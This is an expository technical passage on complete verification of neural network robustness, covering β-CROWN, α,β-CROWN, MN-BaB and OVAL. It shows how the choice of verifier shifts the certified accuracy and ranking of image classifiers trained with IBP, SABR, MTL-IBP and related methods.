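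Suppose that for the case $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ in some other network, CROWN finds the lower bound $0.5 + x_1 + x_2$. Over the full square, this bound has a minimum of −1.5 at $(-1, -1)$, but that corner violates $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$. Within the case, the bound is at least 0.5.

β-CROWN, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds the restriction to the bound with a multiplier $\beta \ge 0$. Within the case, $\beta(x_1 + x_2)$ is never negative, so subtracting it can only lower the bound, which therefore remains valid:

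$$m \;\ge\; 0.5 + x_1 + x_2 - \beta(x_1 + x_2) \;\ge\; 0.5 - 2\,|1 - \beta|.$$

The right-hand side is the minimum over the full square, so the verifier can still use the closed-form last step. With $\beta = 0$, the bound is −1.5, the same as CROWN's. With $\beta = 1$, the $x$ terms cancel and the bound is 0.5, which is positive, so this case is verified.

In a deep network, each split neuron has its own multiplier. When the backward substitution reaches that neuron's input $z$, the verifier subtracts $\beta z$ if the case requires $z \ge 0$ and adds $\beta z$ if it requires $z \le 0$. It then continues the substitution back to the image. The final bound has the same form as before, but the coefficients $a$ and the constant $d$ now depend on the multipliers as well as the slopes:

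$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1,\; \beta \ge 0} \; \bigl( a^\top x_0 + d - \epsilon\,\|a\|_1 \bigr).$$

As in α-CROWN, the verifier searches for better values by gradient steps and can stop at any point. Wang and colleagues used 20 steps. They proved that, with the inner-layer limits fixed, the best values give the same bound as the triangle LP with the split constraints added. In their tests, optimising β shortened verification more than optimising α did.

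The multipliers are also necessary for completeness, because some combinations of splits contradict each other. For example, if one neuron has input $x_1$ and another has input $x_1 - 0.5$, no image can make the first input negative and the second positive. As the two multipliers for this case grow together, its lower bound rises without limit, so the verifier can discard it. The earlier branch-and-bound tool by Xu and colleagues optimised the slopes but had no multipliers for the splits, so it needed a separate LP solver to find such contradictions.

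Splitting can also certify images beyond the one-neuron limit. Wang and colleagues tested 200 digit images on an adversarially trained network. The triangle LP certified only 14.0% of them, even with optimised inner bounds, while branch and bound with β-CROWN certified 70.5%, even though it was stopped early. An attack showed that at most 76.5% could be certified.

### α,β-CROWN on a graphics processor

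The tool α,β-CROWN combines optimised slopes, split multipliers and branch and bound. Before splitting, it optimises only the slopes, including those that determine the inner-layer limits. It then takes a batch of open cases, splits each on one neuron, and optimises the slopes and multipliers of all the resulting cases together. The calculations are mostly the same matrix operations as in an ordinary run of the network, so a GPU can process many cases in parallel.

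Batch size depends on the network. In the 2021 experiments, on a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, Wang and colleagues used batches of up to 4,096 cases for small CIFAR-10 networks but only 8 for a residual network, which has connections that skip layers. Their algorithm also limits the number of open cases, because storing them all can take more memory than is available.

A split can tighten the limits of every later layer, but De Palma and colleagues estimate that updating them all takes thousands of extra bound computations per case for a medium-sized convolutional network. Both their verifier and the 2021 version of β-CROWN therefore compute the inner limits once, at the root, and afterwards change only those of the split neurons. This makes the bounds looser but lets the verifier examine many more cases in the same time, which both groups found worthwhile on most of their networks.

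The tool has changed since then. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes two papers on cutting planes among its citations for the current version. Cutting planes are additional linear constraints that remove impossible combinations of values from the relaxation. A score "with α,β-CROWN" therefore depends on which version was used.

### Which neuron to split

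The verifier could find the best split by trying every unstable neuron and bounding both resulting cases, but this would take far too long. Practical rules only estimate how much each split would help. BaBSR, a widely used rule, scores all the neurons with a single backward pass through the network.

Filtered smart branching (FSB), which De Palma and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses similar scores to select at most two candidates per layer. It then bounds both cases for each candidate with a fast method and chooses the candidate whose worse case has the highest bound. Davis and colleagues describe FSB as the current state-of-the-art rule in α,β-CROWN.

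Looking only one split ahead can miss a good combination of splits. In the running example, splitting both neurons settles the image, but FSB would find no benefit in either split because the worse case stays at −0.5 whichever neuron comes first. Finding the benefit requires simulating both splits together. In α,β-CROWN, Davis and colleagues simulated two levels of splits for 15 candidate neurons in the first five rounds, then used FSB.

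On six image classifiers, the change to branching gave average speedups of 15% to 24% among instances that the tool proved by branch and bound. The tool solved only two more instances out of 1,072, so on these networks and timeouts the change saved time but hardly affected the score.

A different approach starts from the failed attack. In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, Li, Song and Li (2026) take the corner where the linear bound is lowest and check which neurons' relaxations are loose there. In their example, one neuron has inputs from −2 to 18 and another has inputs from −4 to 4. The first has the wider range, but if their inputs at the corner are 8 and 0, the first chord is 1 above the ReLU and the second is 2 above it. If both neurons affect the margin equally, splitting the second removes twice as much error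 at that point.

The same reasoning explains the first split in the table. At $(1, -1)$, the chord for $x_1 + x_2$ is 1 too high, while the chord for $x_1 - x_2$ is exact. At $(1, 1)$, where the bound is lowest after the first split, the chord for $x_1 - x_2$ is 1 too high.

All of these rules lead to the same verdict if the search finishes, but they can produce trees of very different sizes. The order in which the verifier examines open cases matters less for proving robustness, since it must settle every case. If the image is not robust, a good order can lead to a counterexample much sooner.

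### MN-BaB: constraints on groups of neurons

Instead of splitting more, a verifier can make each bound tighter. In the example, the two ReLU outputs never add up to more than 2, which separate chords cannot express. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the outputs, the verifier can add this joint constraint to the margin with a multiplier $\gamma \ge 0$:

$$m \;\ge\; 2.5 - r_1 - r_2 + \gamma\,(r_1 + r_2 - 2).$$

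The expression in brackets is never positive, so the bound is valid for every such γ. For γ from 0 to 1, the bound is $\gamma - 0.5$, which rises from CROWN's bound of −0.5 at $\gamma = 0$ to 0.5 at $\gamma = 1$, where the outputs cancel. The bound of 0.5 proves the image robust without any splits.

MN-BaB, introduced in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022), uses this idea throughout the search. It combines joint constraints from the incomplete verifier PRIMA with the slopes and split multipliers of β-CROWN, and optimises all three sets of parameters together on a GPU. The joint constraints make each bound slower to compute, but they reduced the number of cases by two to three orders of magnitude on two residual networks.

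The multipliers also guide the splitting. A large γ means the bound depends heavily on the corresponding joint constraint. MN-BaB's branching rule, the active constraint score (ACS), adds up how strongly these constraints depend on each neuron's input and output, then favours the neuron with the largest total.

MN-BaB can optionally divide each neuron's score by the estimated computation needed to split it. It recomputes bounds only for layers after the split neuron, so a split near the input usually takes more computation than one near the output. With this adjustment, MN-BaB can choose a slightly less useful neuron if the resulting cases are much faster to bound.

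Ferrari and colleagues measured the effect of each part on the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images at 1/255. Both networks had the same architecture and adversarial training, but network B had stronger regularisation, which made it easier to verify:

| Version of MN-BaB | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| One-neuron bounds, no splits | 30% | 58% |
| Joint constraints, no splits | 39% | 61% |
| One-neuron bounds, BaBSR splits | 42% | 61% |
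| Joint constraints, BaBSR splits | 47% | 63% |
| Joint constraints, ACS splits | 51% | 65% |
| Joint constraints, ACS splits with cost adjustment | 55% | 67% |
| Upper bound from an attack | 75% | 71% |

From the simplest version of the verifier to the full one, certified accuracy rises by 25 percentage points for network A and 9 for network B. Joint constraints and splits each help alone, and they help more when combined. With only 100 images, each image counts for one percentage point, so the small differences for network B are weak evidence.

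Joint constraints for every neuron can take too long to compute, especially at the root. Without splits, they raised the average time for network A from 0.4 to 13.2 seconds per image.

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute joint constraints for only a small group of neurons, selected with existing branching rules. The idea is that a neuron worth splitting probably has a loose relaxation, so it may also benefit from a joint constraint. With this method added, Marabou, a verifier that runs on CPUs, solved 49% more queries than the standard version. Their networks were fully connected digit classifiers, so it is unclear how much the method would help on a convolutional network like CNN7.

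### OVAL

OVAL also runs branch and bound on a GPU but computes the bounds differently. The 2021 version by De Palma and colleagues divides the triangle LP into small problems, each covering one or two neighbouring layers. Neighbouring problems have separate copies of the values they share, and multipliers penalise differences between the copies. Each small problem has a closed-form solution. Any choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, and the best choice gives the same bound as the LP.

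OVAL at first spends only a few optimisation steps on each case. It switches to more steps per case deeper in the tree, where further splits tend to improve the bound less. It processes between 100 and 1,600 cases at a time, starting with those that have the lowest bounds. Its code repository, *oval bab*, offers input splitting, the BaBSR and FSB rules, and a gradient-based attack to search for counterexamples. Another version of OVAL uses the tighter one-neuron constraints of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues and keeps only a small set of the most useful ones.

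### The cascade

Branch and bound is usually the last stage of a cascade, after an attack and one or more fast verifiers. For the four images in the example, interval bounds prove the one with $c = 4.5$, CROWN proves the one with $c = 3.5$, and an attack disproves the one with $c = 1.5$, so only the image with $c = 2.5$ needs branch and bound.

An early attack is useful because bounds alone cannot prove that an image is non-robust. Without a counterexample from the attack, the verifier would keep splitting until it ran out of time or reached a case small enough to reveal one. If all the stages are sound, their order affects the running time but not which verdict is correct. The order can still affect the score if the early stages use up time that branch and bound needs.

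In their tests of α,β-CROWN, Davis and colleagues ran an attack first, then an incomplete verifier, and finally branch and bound. The amount of work left for branch and bound varied widely between networks. With the FSB branching heuristic, the tool solved 59 of 72 instances for a CIFAR-10 residual network, but only 19 of those were proofs that needed branch and bound. For a Tiny ImageNet network, it solved 129 of 200, and 116 of those were such proofs. An evaluation that stopped before branch and bound would have missed most of the proofs for the Tiny ImageNet network.

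For certified training, Kaulen and colleagues used a software library that provides interval bounds, CROWN-IBP and CROWN for quick proofs, and the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack for quick counterexamples. For complete verification they used α,β-CROWN. Careful tuning of settings such as the batch size and the branching rule can improve its results considerably, but they kept the standard configuration for every network because tuned settings might have favored one training method or architecture over another.

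## How far do scores and rankings move when only the verifier changes?

Changing the verifier moves the certified accuracy of some networks by less than two percentage points and that of others by more than sixty. It can also reverse a ranking of training methods. The clearest evidence is an experiment in which Mao and colleagues ran three verifiers on the same six networks. Each network is a CNN7 for CIFAR-10, trained with a different method and tested at a radius of 2/255. Within each row, the weights and the 10,000 test images stay the same:

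| Training method | Interval bounds | CROWN-IBP bounds | MN-BaB | Adversarial accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% | 67.49% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% | 57.28% | 67.60% |
| TAPS | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% | 62.62% | 74.44% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 65.56% | 77.86% |
| STAPS | 0.72% | 30.92% | 64.21% | 66.09% | 77.05% |
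| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% | 78.82% |

The MN-BaB column gives the score of the whole cascade. The attack used to measure adversarial accuracy combined a gradient search with MN-BaB's own search for counterexamples.

The choice of verifier hardly matters for the IBP-trained network. Interval bounds certify 5,422 images, CROWN-IBP bounds certify 35 more, and MN-BaB adds another 142. The attack shows that at most 5,610 images can be robust, so interval bounds alone certify at least 96% of the robust ones.

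On the MTL-IBP network, by contrast, interval bounds certify 62 images, CROWN-IBP bounds 2,331 and MN-BaB 6,441. Evaluating with interval bounds would miss 99% of the images that MN-BaB proves robust, and evaluating with CROWN-IBP bounds would miss almost two thirds.

The other four networks fall in between. From the weakest verifier to the strongest, the CROWN-IBP-trained network gains about 7 points, TAPS 33, SABR 51 and STAPS 63. Most of the CROWN-IBP-trained network's gain comes from switching from interval bounds to the CROWN-IBP bounds used in its training, which adds 4.94 points. The same switch adds only 0.35 points for the IBP-trained network, which leads by 4.30 points with interval bounds but trails by 0.29 with CROWN-IBP bounds, even though both verifiers are fast and incomplete.

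### The reversed ranking

Interval bounds rank the six networks, from best to worst, as IBP, CROWN-IBP, TAPS, SABR, STAPS, and MTL-IBP. MN-BaB ranks them in exactly the opposite order. CROWN-IBP bounds order only one of the 15 pairs of networks the same way as MN-BaB does, the IBP-trained and CROWN-IBP-trained networks.

The IBP-trained network's certified accuracy is 53.6 points higher than the MTL-IBP network's with interval bounds, but 8.4 points lower with MN-BaB.

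Some positions in these rankings are much less certain than others. STAPS and MTL-IBP are only 10 images apart with interval bounds and 20 apart with MN-BaB. Mao and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds and certified the results with the full cascade. MTL-IBP averaged 64.00%, STAPS 63.96% and SABR 63.62%, with standard deviations between 0.22 and 0.37 points, so another seed could easily reorder these three. IBP and CROWN-IBP training averaged 55.32% and 56.69%, too far behind for the gap to be seed noise. The repeated runs don't include interval scores, so they can't be used to measure how much those scores vary between seeds.

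We can also check the rankings against true robust accuracy, which must lie between the MN-BaB score and adversarial accuracy. For TAPS, this range is 61.27% to 62.62%, which is entirely below the range for SABR (starting at 63.61%) and above the range for the CROWN-IBP-trained network (ending at 57.28%). Comparing ranges this way shows which network is more robust on this test set for 12 of the 15 pairs, and interval bounds rank the less robust network first in all 12. The order remains unresolved for the three pairs among SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP, because the images that MN-BaB left undecided could change it.

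Anyone who chose among these networks by interval score would therefore pick the IBP-trained one, even though its ordinary accuracy is 11.3 points lower than the MTL-IBP network's and its true robust accuracy is at least 8.3 points lower.

### Six networks are not six methods

The main caveat is that the reversal concerns these particular networks and does not show how well each method could do if tuned for interval bounds. Mao and colleagues state that they tuned to maximise certified accuracy, which they measured with MN-BaB. Settings that help under a strong verifier can be very poor choices under a weak one.

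Written out, MTL-IBP's weighted average of the attack loss and the interval-bound loss shows why this matters:

$$\mathcal{L}_\alpha = (1 - \alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the method is adversarial training, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is IBP training. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the slopes in α-CROWN.) De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, call a loss "expressive" if one coefficient can move it continuously between adversarial training and IBP training. They prove that SABR's loss is also expressive, with the relative size of the small box as the coefficient. Müller and colleagues had already described how SABR becomes adversarial training when the box has size zero and standard certified training when it fills the whole perturbation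 set.

IBP training is one of the available settings of both MTL-IBP and SABR, so either method, if well tuned, should be able to match it under any verifier, apart from seed noise and minor training details. With $\alpha = 1$, which makes MTL-IBP the same as IBP training, the MTL-IBP network could have scored about 54% under interval bounds instead of 0.62%.

The settings behind the table are close to the opposite extreme. For MTL-IBP at this radius, Mao and colleagues tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 and chose 0.01, which gave the interval loss a weight of only 1%. For SABR, they used boxes with a tenth of the training radius and also multiplied the interval bounds by 0.8 at each ReLU, which further weakens the pressure towards tight intervals.

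To test how the coefficient $\alpha$ affects scores under different verifiers, De Palma and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with a range of $\alpha$ values and evaluated each on the first 1,000 test images. As $\alpha$ increased, ordinary accuracy fell steadily. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the interval score generally rose, but the scores from tighter verifiers could rise and then fall. MTL-IBP best balanced ordinary accuracy and branch-and-bound certified accuracy at an $\alpha$ between 0.001 and 0.01. They conclude that less precise verifiers require larger coefficients.

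Mao and colleagues found that weakening interval regularisation at first improved both ordinary and certified accuracy. Past some point, ordinary accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy dropped sharply, even when MN-BaB was the verifier.

A fair comparison under interval bounds would tune every method for those bounds, which none of these experiments did. Such tuning would probably narrow the gap between methods considerably by moving the newer ones most of the way back to IBP training. The resulting networks would probably also lose much of their advantage under MN-BaB, where the IBP-trained network reached only 55.99%.

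Despite this caveat, running a fast verifier on published networks is still unsafe, because developers usually tuned those networks, like the ones in the table, for branch and bound.

### Full CROWN and a larger radius

Full CROWN often gives tighter bounds than CROWN-IBP, and Kaulen and colleagues provide CROWN scores for four methods. They retrained networks with settings from earlier papers to check that their software could reproduce the published results, then evaluated them with CROWN and with an attack. The difference between the two scores is the most that any stronger verifier could add:

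| Training method | CROWN, 2/255 | Adversarial accuracy, 2/255 | Difference | CROWN, 8/255 | Adversarial accuracy, 8/255 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 53.21% | 57.50% | 4.29 | 33.63% | 36.93% | 3.30 |
| CROWN-IBP | 53.97% | 57.82% | 3.85 | 33.13% | 35.68% | 2.55 |
| SABR | 46.29% | 64.06% | 17.77 | 34.47% | 38.77% | 4.30 |
| MTL-IBP | 50.09% | 68.76% | 18.67 | 32.33% | 38.06% | 5.73 |

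At 2/255, the two older methods still come first, but MTL-IBP is now less than 4 points behind the leader, compared with more than 31 points with CROWN-IBP bounds in the earlier table. The original MTL-IBP network from De Palma and colleagues shows a similar pattern, scoring 0.00% with interval bounds, 51.35% with the better of the CROWN and interval bounds, and 63.24% with branch and bound.

This suggests that tighter limits for the inner layers make a large difference for MTL-IBP networks, since CROWN and CROWN-IBP bounds differ in these limits. But the scores of 23.31% and 51.35% belong to different networks. The second network was trained with an even smaller coefficient, 0.004, which would normally make it harder to certify, so the coefficient is unlikely to explain its higher score. Running both verifiers on the same network would show how much the tighter limits matter.

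The order of the newer methods also changes. SABR is 21 points ahead of MTL-IBP with CROWN-IBP bounds but almost 4 points behind with CROWN. Here too, the networks differ as well as the verifiers, so the change can't be attributed to the verifier alone.

At 8/255, the verifier matters much less. All four CROWN scores are within about 2 points of each other, and a stronger verifier could add at most 5.73 points to any of them. The actual gain is probably much smaller. For their MTL-IBP network at this radius, De Palma and colleagues measured 34.64% with interval bounds, still 34.64% after adding CROWN, and 35.44% with branch and bound. The strongest verifier added 0.80 points over the weakest, compared with 63.24 points at the smaller radius.

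However, small changes in score can alter a ranking when the methods are close. Mao and colleagues found that, with MN-BaB at 8/255, five of the six methods scored between 35.11% and 35.41%. That 0.30-point range is smaller than the 0.80 points that branch and bound added to the MTL-IBP network's score.

Retraining can matter more than the verifier at this radius. The retrained MTL-IBP network scored 32.33% with CROWN, 2.31 points below the original's 34.64%. Part of that difference may come from the evaluation, because the original score used the better of two bounds and CROWN can be looser than interval bounds at large radii. A one-point difference between 8/255 scores from different papers is therefore weak evidence about the training methods.

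The two settings differ in their training hyperparameters as well as their radius. De Palma and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.5 for MTL-IBP at 8/255, over a hundred times larger than at 2/255. Mao and colleagues increased SABR's relative box size from 0.1 at 2/255 to 0.7 at 8/255. Both choices bring training closer to IBP, which keeps interval bounds tight.

### Other datasets

The 2/255 setting on CIFAR-10 is an extreme case. De Palma and colleagues evaluated their MTL-IBP networks with three levels of verification on four datasets, including ImageNet64, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes reduced to 64 by 64 pixels:

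| Dataset and radius | Coefficient α | Interval bounds | Better of CROWN and interval bounds | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.1 | 0.01 | 96.67% | 97.17% | 98.38% |
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 | 0.08 | 92.45% | 92.45% | 93.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.004 | 0.00% | 51.35% | 63.24% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.5 | 34.64% | 34.64% | 35.44% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 0.01 | 0.11% | 23.65% | 26.09% |
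| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 0.05 | 1.41% | 10.87% | 12.13% |

Interval bounds fail almost completely on three of the six networks, but CROWN recovers most of the loss. On Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet64, CROWN certifies about 90% as many images as branch and bound. Branch and bound adds 11.89 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and less than 2.5 points everywhere else. Kaulen and colleagues also report that complete verification helps most on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and that elsewhere incomplete methods often certify most of the provably robust images.

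A network trained with a small coefficient can still have a high interval score. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the interval score was 96.67% on handwritten digits and 0.11% on Tiny ImageNet. The digit network was trained at twice the test radius, which may have helped, and classifying digits is a much easier task.

The same experiments compare MTL-IBP with two similar methods. CC-IBP takes a weighted average of the margins instead of the losses, and Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the losses. On CIFAR-10 at both radii and on ImageNet64, the three methods ranked in the same order under CROWN as under branch and bound. On Tiny ImageNet the order changed, but their scores under branch and bound spanned only 0.30 points.

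Interval bounds were less reliable for ranking, even among these similar methods. On ImageNet64, Exp-IBP came last under interval bounds, with a certified accuracy of 0.19%, but first under branch and bound, with 13.30%. On handwritten digits at 0.1, MTL-IBP was 2.37 points ahead of CC-IBP under interval bounds but 0.05 points behind under branch and bound.

### Choosing between settings of one method

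Even if a fast verifier misjudges different methods, it might still rank settings of the same method correctly, which would save a lot of computing time. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues list about 237 hours for the search over training settings and about 1,315 hours for complete verification of only ten of the resulting networks.

They therefore scored each network only with fast verifiers, up to full CROWN, during the search, and afterwards ran α,β-CROWN on networks from the trade-off front. A network is on this front if no other network in the search matches or beats it on both ordinary and certified accuracy and beats it on at least one. Where the front contained clusters of nearly identical networks, they verified only one from each cluster.

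To check the fast score, they compared its ranking of these networks with the ranking from complete verification. They used Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of networks and $d_i$ is the difference between network $i$'s positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. The number of networks is in brackets:

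| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.74 (11) | 1.00 (13) | 0.62 (9) |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.85 (10) | 1.00 (8) | 0.70 (5) |
| SABR | 0.67 (11) | 0.84 (12) | 0.39 (7) |
| MTL-IBP | 0.33 (10) | 0.98 (12) | 1.00 (2) |

At 8/255, CROWN ranks the settings almost as well as complete verification does. At 2/255, it is much less reliable for the newer methods. The two rankings of ten MTL-IBP networks have a correlation of 0.33, so a typical network moves about 3.3 places between them, compared with about 4.1 for a random order.

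The samples are too small for precise conclusions. With ten networks, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level. MTL-IBP at 2/255 falls well short, and SABR, with 11 networks, barely passes.

The average correlation over all twelve entries is 0.76, which Kaulen and colleagues call high overall. But it weights every entry equally, including MTL-IBP on Tiny ImageNet, where the correlation can only be 1 or −1 because there are two networks. It also combines an average of 0.95 at 8/255 with one of 0.65 at 2/255, so it represents neither well.

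Near ties explain some of the disagreement. On the final MTL-IBP front at 2/255, complete verification scores run from 62.82% to 64.61%, but roughly half of the networks fall between 64.54% and 64.61%, a difference of seven images, so ranking them incorrectly matters very little. At 8/255, scores run from 32.55% to 35.74% on the MTL-IBP front and from 28.33% to 35.35% on the IBP front, so the differences a fast verifier has to detect are larger.

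The IBP front at 2/255 is just as narrow, from 54.29% to 55.99%, but its correlation is 0.74, so near ties can't be the whole explanation. Complete verification adds little to the scores of IBP-trained networks, which leaves less room for their order to change.

A high correlation is also less informative when the comparison covers only networks on the front. On a front, a network with a higher certified score must have lower ordinary accuracy, or it would beat its neighbour on both measures. Sorting the networks by fast certified score therefore gives the same order as sorting them by ordinary accuracy from lowest to highest. A high correlation shows that the trade-off persists under complete verification, but it is little evidence that CROWN can distinguish good settings from bad ones across the whole search.

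The correlation might be higher across all settings, because many poor ones would presumably score badly with both verifiers. It might be lower, because the search discards any network that is robust but hard for CROWN to certify. Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only the front and say that a full analysis would take too much computation.

Their search at 2/255 also required a fast certified score of at least 40%. The MTL-IBP network from Mao and colleagues scored 23.31% with CROWN-IBP bounds. Unless full CROWN raised that score to at least 40%, the search would have rejected the network, even though MN-BaB certified it at 64.41%, only 0.20 points below the search's best MTL-IBP result.

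Kaulen and colleagues defend the fast score by pointing to the networks their search produced. One MTL-IBP network reached 64.54% certified and 79.87% ordinary accuracy, compared with 64.41% and 78.82% for the earlier MTL-IBP network. The gain in certified accuracy is well within seed noise, but ordinary accuracy rose by about one percentage point. For CROWN-IBP training, they found a network with 60.94% certified and 76.33% ordinary accuracy, up from 57.11% and 67.60%.

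These results are good evidence that CROWN is useful for making a shortlist, but they don't show that it is enough for the final choice, which relied on α,β-CROWN scores.

Interval bounds would be much worse for choosing coefficients at 2/255. They certified 0.00% for the MTL-IBP, CC-IBP and Exp-IBP networks, while branch and bound certified between 61.65% and 63.78%. A search that relied on interval bounds could not rank these networks, and would favour larger coefficients until MTL-IBP was close to ordinary IBP training.

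## Why do some training methods need a stronger verifier than others?

The training loss determines how tight a network's interval bounds become, and so how strong a verifier the network needs. SABR and MTL-IBP penalise loose intervals far less than IBP training does, so their networks often need a stronger verifier. Both methods still keep the number of unstable neurons low, which probably explains why branch and bound succeeds on their networks but fails on most adversarially trained ones.

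### What each loss rewards

Interval propagation places each margin $m_i$ within a radius $\delta_i$ of a centre $\bar m_i$, so the guaranteed lower bound is $\bar m_i - \delta_i$. The IBP loss is the usual cross-entropy loss with these lower bounds in place of the margins:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}} = \ln\Bigl(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-(\bar m_i - \delta_i)}\Bigr).$$

Training can reduce this loss by raising the centres or shrinking the radii. Müller and colleagues point out that these aims generally conflict, because a robust network has to ignore fine detail that could help it classify the image.

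SABR uses the same formula on a smaller box:

1. Run an attack to find an image in the perturbation set with a high loss.
2. Choose a box of radius $\lambda\epsilon$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.
3. Centre the box on the attacked image, then move it inwards just far enough to fit inside the perturbation set.
4. Compute interval bounds over this box, and the loss from those bounds.

MTL-IBP keeps the full box but gives its loss only a small weight $\alpha$, with the attack loss making up the rest.

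In the earlier example, the image with $c = 2.5$ has a true smallest margin of 0.5 and an interval bound of −1.5, a gap of 2. If the attack finds a worst-case point, the interval bound over SABR's box is $0.5 - 2\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, that bound is 0.3 and the gap is 0.2, a tenth of the full-box gap. The last two columns of the table show how much each loss would fall if training raised the margin by 0.1 everywhere, or if it left the true margin unchanged and narrowed the full-box gap from 2 to 1.9. For SABR, the last column assumes that the small-box gap stays a tenth of the full-box gap.

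| Loss | Value | Fall if the margin rises by 0.1 | Fall if the gap narrows by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 1.70 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| SABR, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.55 | 0.041 | 0.004 |
| MTL-IBP, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 0.49 | 0.037 | 0.0008 |
| Attack only | 0.47 | 0.037 | 0 |

The IBP loss falls by the same amount whether the margin rises or the gap narrows. The SABR loss falls about 10 times as much for a higher margin as for a narrower gap, and the MTL-IBP loss about 45 times as much. SABR and MTL-IBP can therefore both reach a low loss while the full-box interval bound is still far below zero.

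Certified accuracy with SABR depends on the position of the box as well as its size. Müller and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 with $\lambda = 0.05$ and certified the first 1,000 test images with MN-BaB. Certified accuracy was 61.0% with the box near the attacked image, 27.4% with it centred on the original image and 28.3% with it in a random position. In the example, a box with $\lambda = 0.1$ around the original image has an interval bound of 2.1 and a loss of only 0.12, so training has little to correct.

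Müller and colleagues also tried the tighter CROWN-IBP bounds inside SABR's box, and certified accuracy fell to 56.7%, so tighter bounds during training don't necessarily make a network easier to certify. They attribute this to the harder optimisation problem that tighter bounds create.

### How intervals grow from layer to layer

A linear layer multiplies the radii by $|W|$. If all its inputs have the same radius, each output's radius is that radius times the sum of the absolute weights leading into the output. Over several layers these factors multiply, so the radius can grow exponentially with depth.

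A ReLU layer partly reverses this growth. It passes on the full radius of a neuron that is always active and reduces the radius of an inactive neuron to zero. For an unstable neuron, the output radius grows half as fast as the input radius. If every input has radius $\delta$ and the centres $\bar x$ vary from neuron to neuron, the average output radius $r$ grows at the rate

$$\frac{dr}{d\delta} = P(\bar x > \delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(-\delta < \bar x < \delta).$$

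As $\delta$ increases, neurons centred at $-\delta$ and $+\delta$ become unstable. The rate rises from 0 to ½ for those at $-\delta$ and falls from 1 to ½ for those at $+\delta$, so the overall rate rises if more centres lie at $-\delta$ than at $+\delta$. Müller and colleagues prove that the average radius grows faster than linearly if this imbalance holds at every distance from zero.

For example, suppose the centres lie between −1 and 1, with three quarters of them below zero and an even spread on each side. The average output radius is then $\delta/4 + \delta^2/8$. Increasing $\delta$ tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, raises this average about 14-fold, from 0.026 to 0.375.

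Trained networks fit the assumption at least roughly. On unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, Müller and colleagues found that 73.8% of neurons were inactive in an IBP-trained network and 64.1% in a SABR-trained one. These totals don't show that the imbalance holds at every distance from zero, and the theorem covers only a single ReLU layer.

In experiments on whole networks, the loss computed from interval bounds grew roughly exponentially with box size for networks trained with IBP or SABR. SABR's small box can therefore weaken the pressure on the radii by much more than the factor $\lambda$. In an adversarially trained network, errors grew only slightly faster than linearly, which Müller and colleagues attribute to its many unstable neurons.

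Certification with interval bounds depends on how much larger the intervals are than the true range of outputs, rather than on their size alone. In the last layer, the absolute weights leading into each output added up to 97.2 on average in the IBP-trained network, compared with 34.3 for SABR and 40.1 for adversarial training. Larger weights widen the intervals, yet interval bounds work best on IBP-trained networks.

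### Propagation tightness

To measure this, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, define propagation tightness as the radius of the smallest box that contains the true outputs, divided by the radius from interval propagation:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{radius of the smallest box}}{\text{radius from interval propagation}}.$$

A $\tau$ of 1 means interval propagation gives the smallest possible box, and a $\tau$ near 0 means its box is far larger than necessary. Doubling all the weights in a linear layer doubles the radii of both boxes and leaves $\tau$ unchanged.

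Suppose one linear layer computes $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, and the next adds them. The output is $2x_1$, which has radius 2 when each input has radius 1. Interval propagation does not account for $x_2$ cancelling and gives a radius of 4, so $\tau = 0.5$.

For linear layers, $\tau$ can equal 1 only if there is no such cancellation. Each path from an input to an output contributes the product of its weights, and these products must have the same sign for all paths between the same input and output. In a two-layer linear network with 10 inputs, 10 outputs and no zero weights, this leaves only 19 of the 100 input-output signs free to choose. These constraints help explain why networks with tight intervals lose ordinary accuracy.

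Exact tightness is intractable to compute for a ReLU network, so Mao and colleagues compute it for a box around the image so small that no neuron changes state. This version of $\tau$ accounts for the cancellations that interval propagation misses, but not for the additional error from unstable neurons. On a small digit network, it differed from the exact value by at most about 0.5% for radii up to the training radius.

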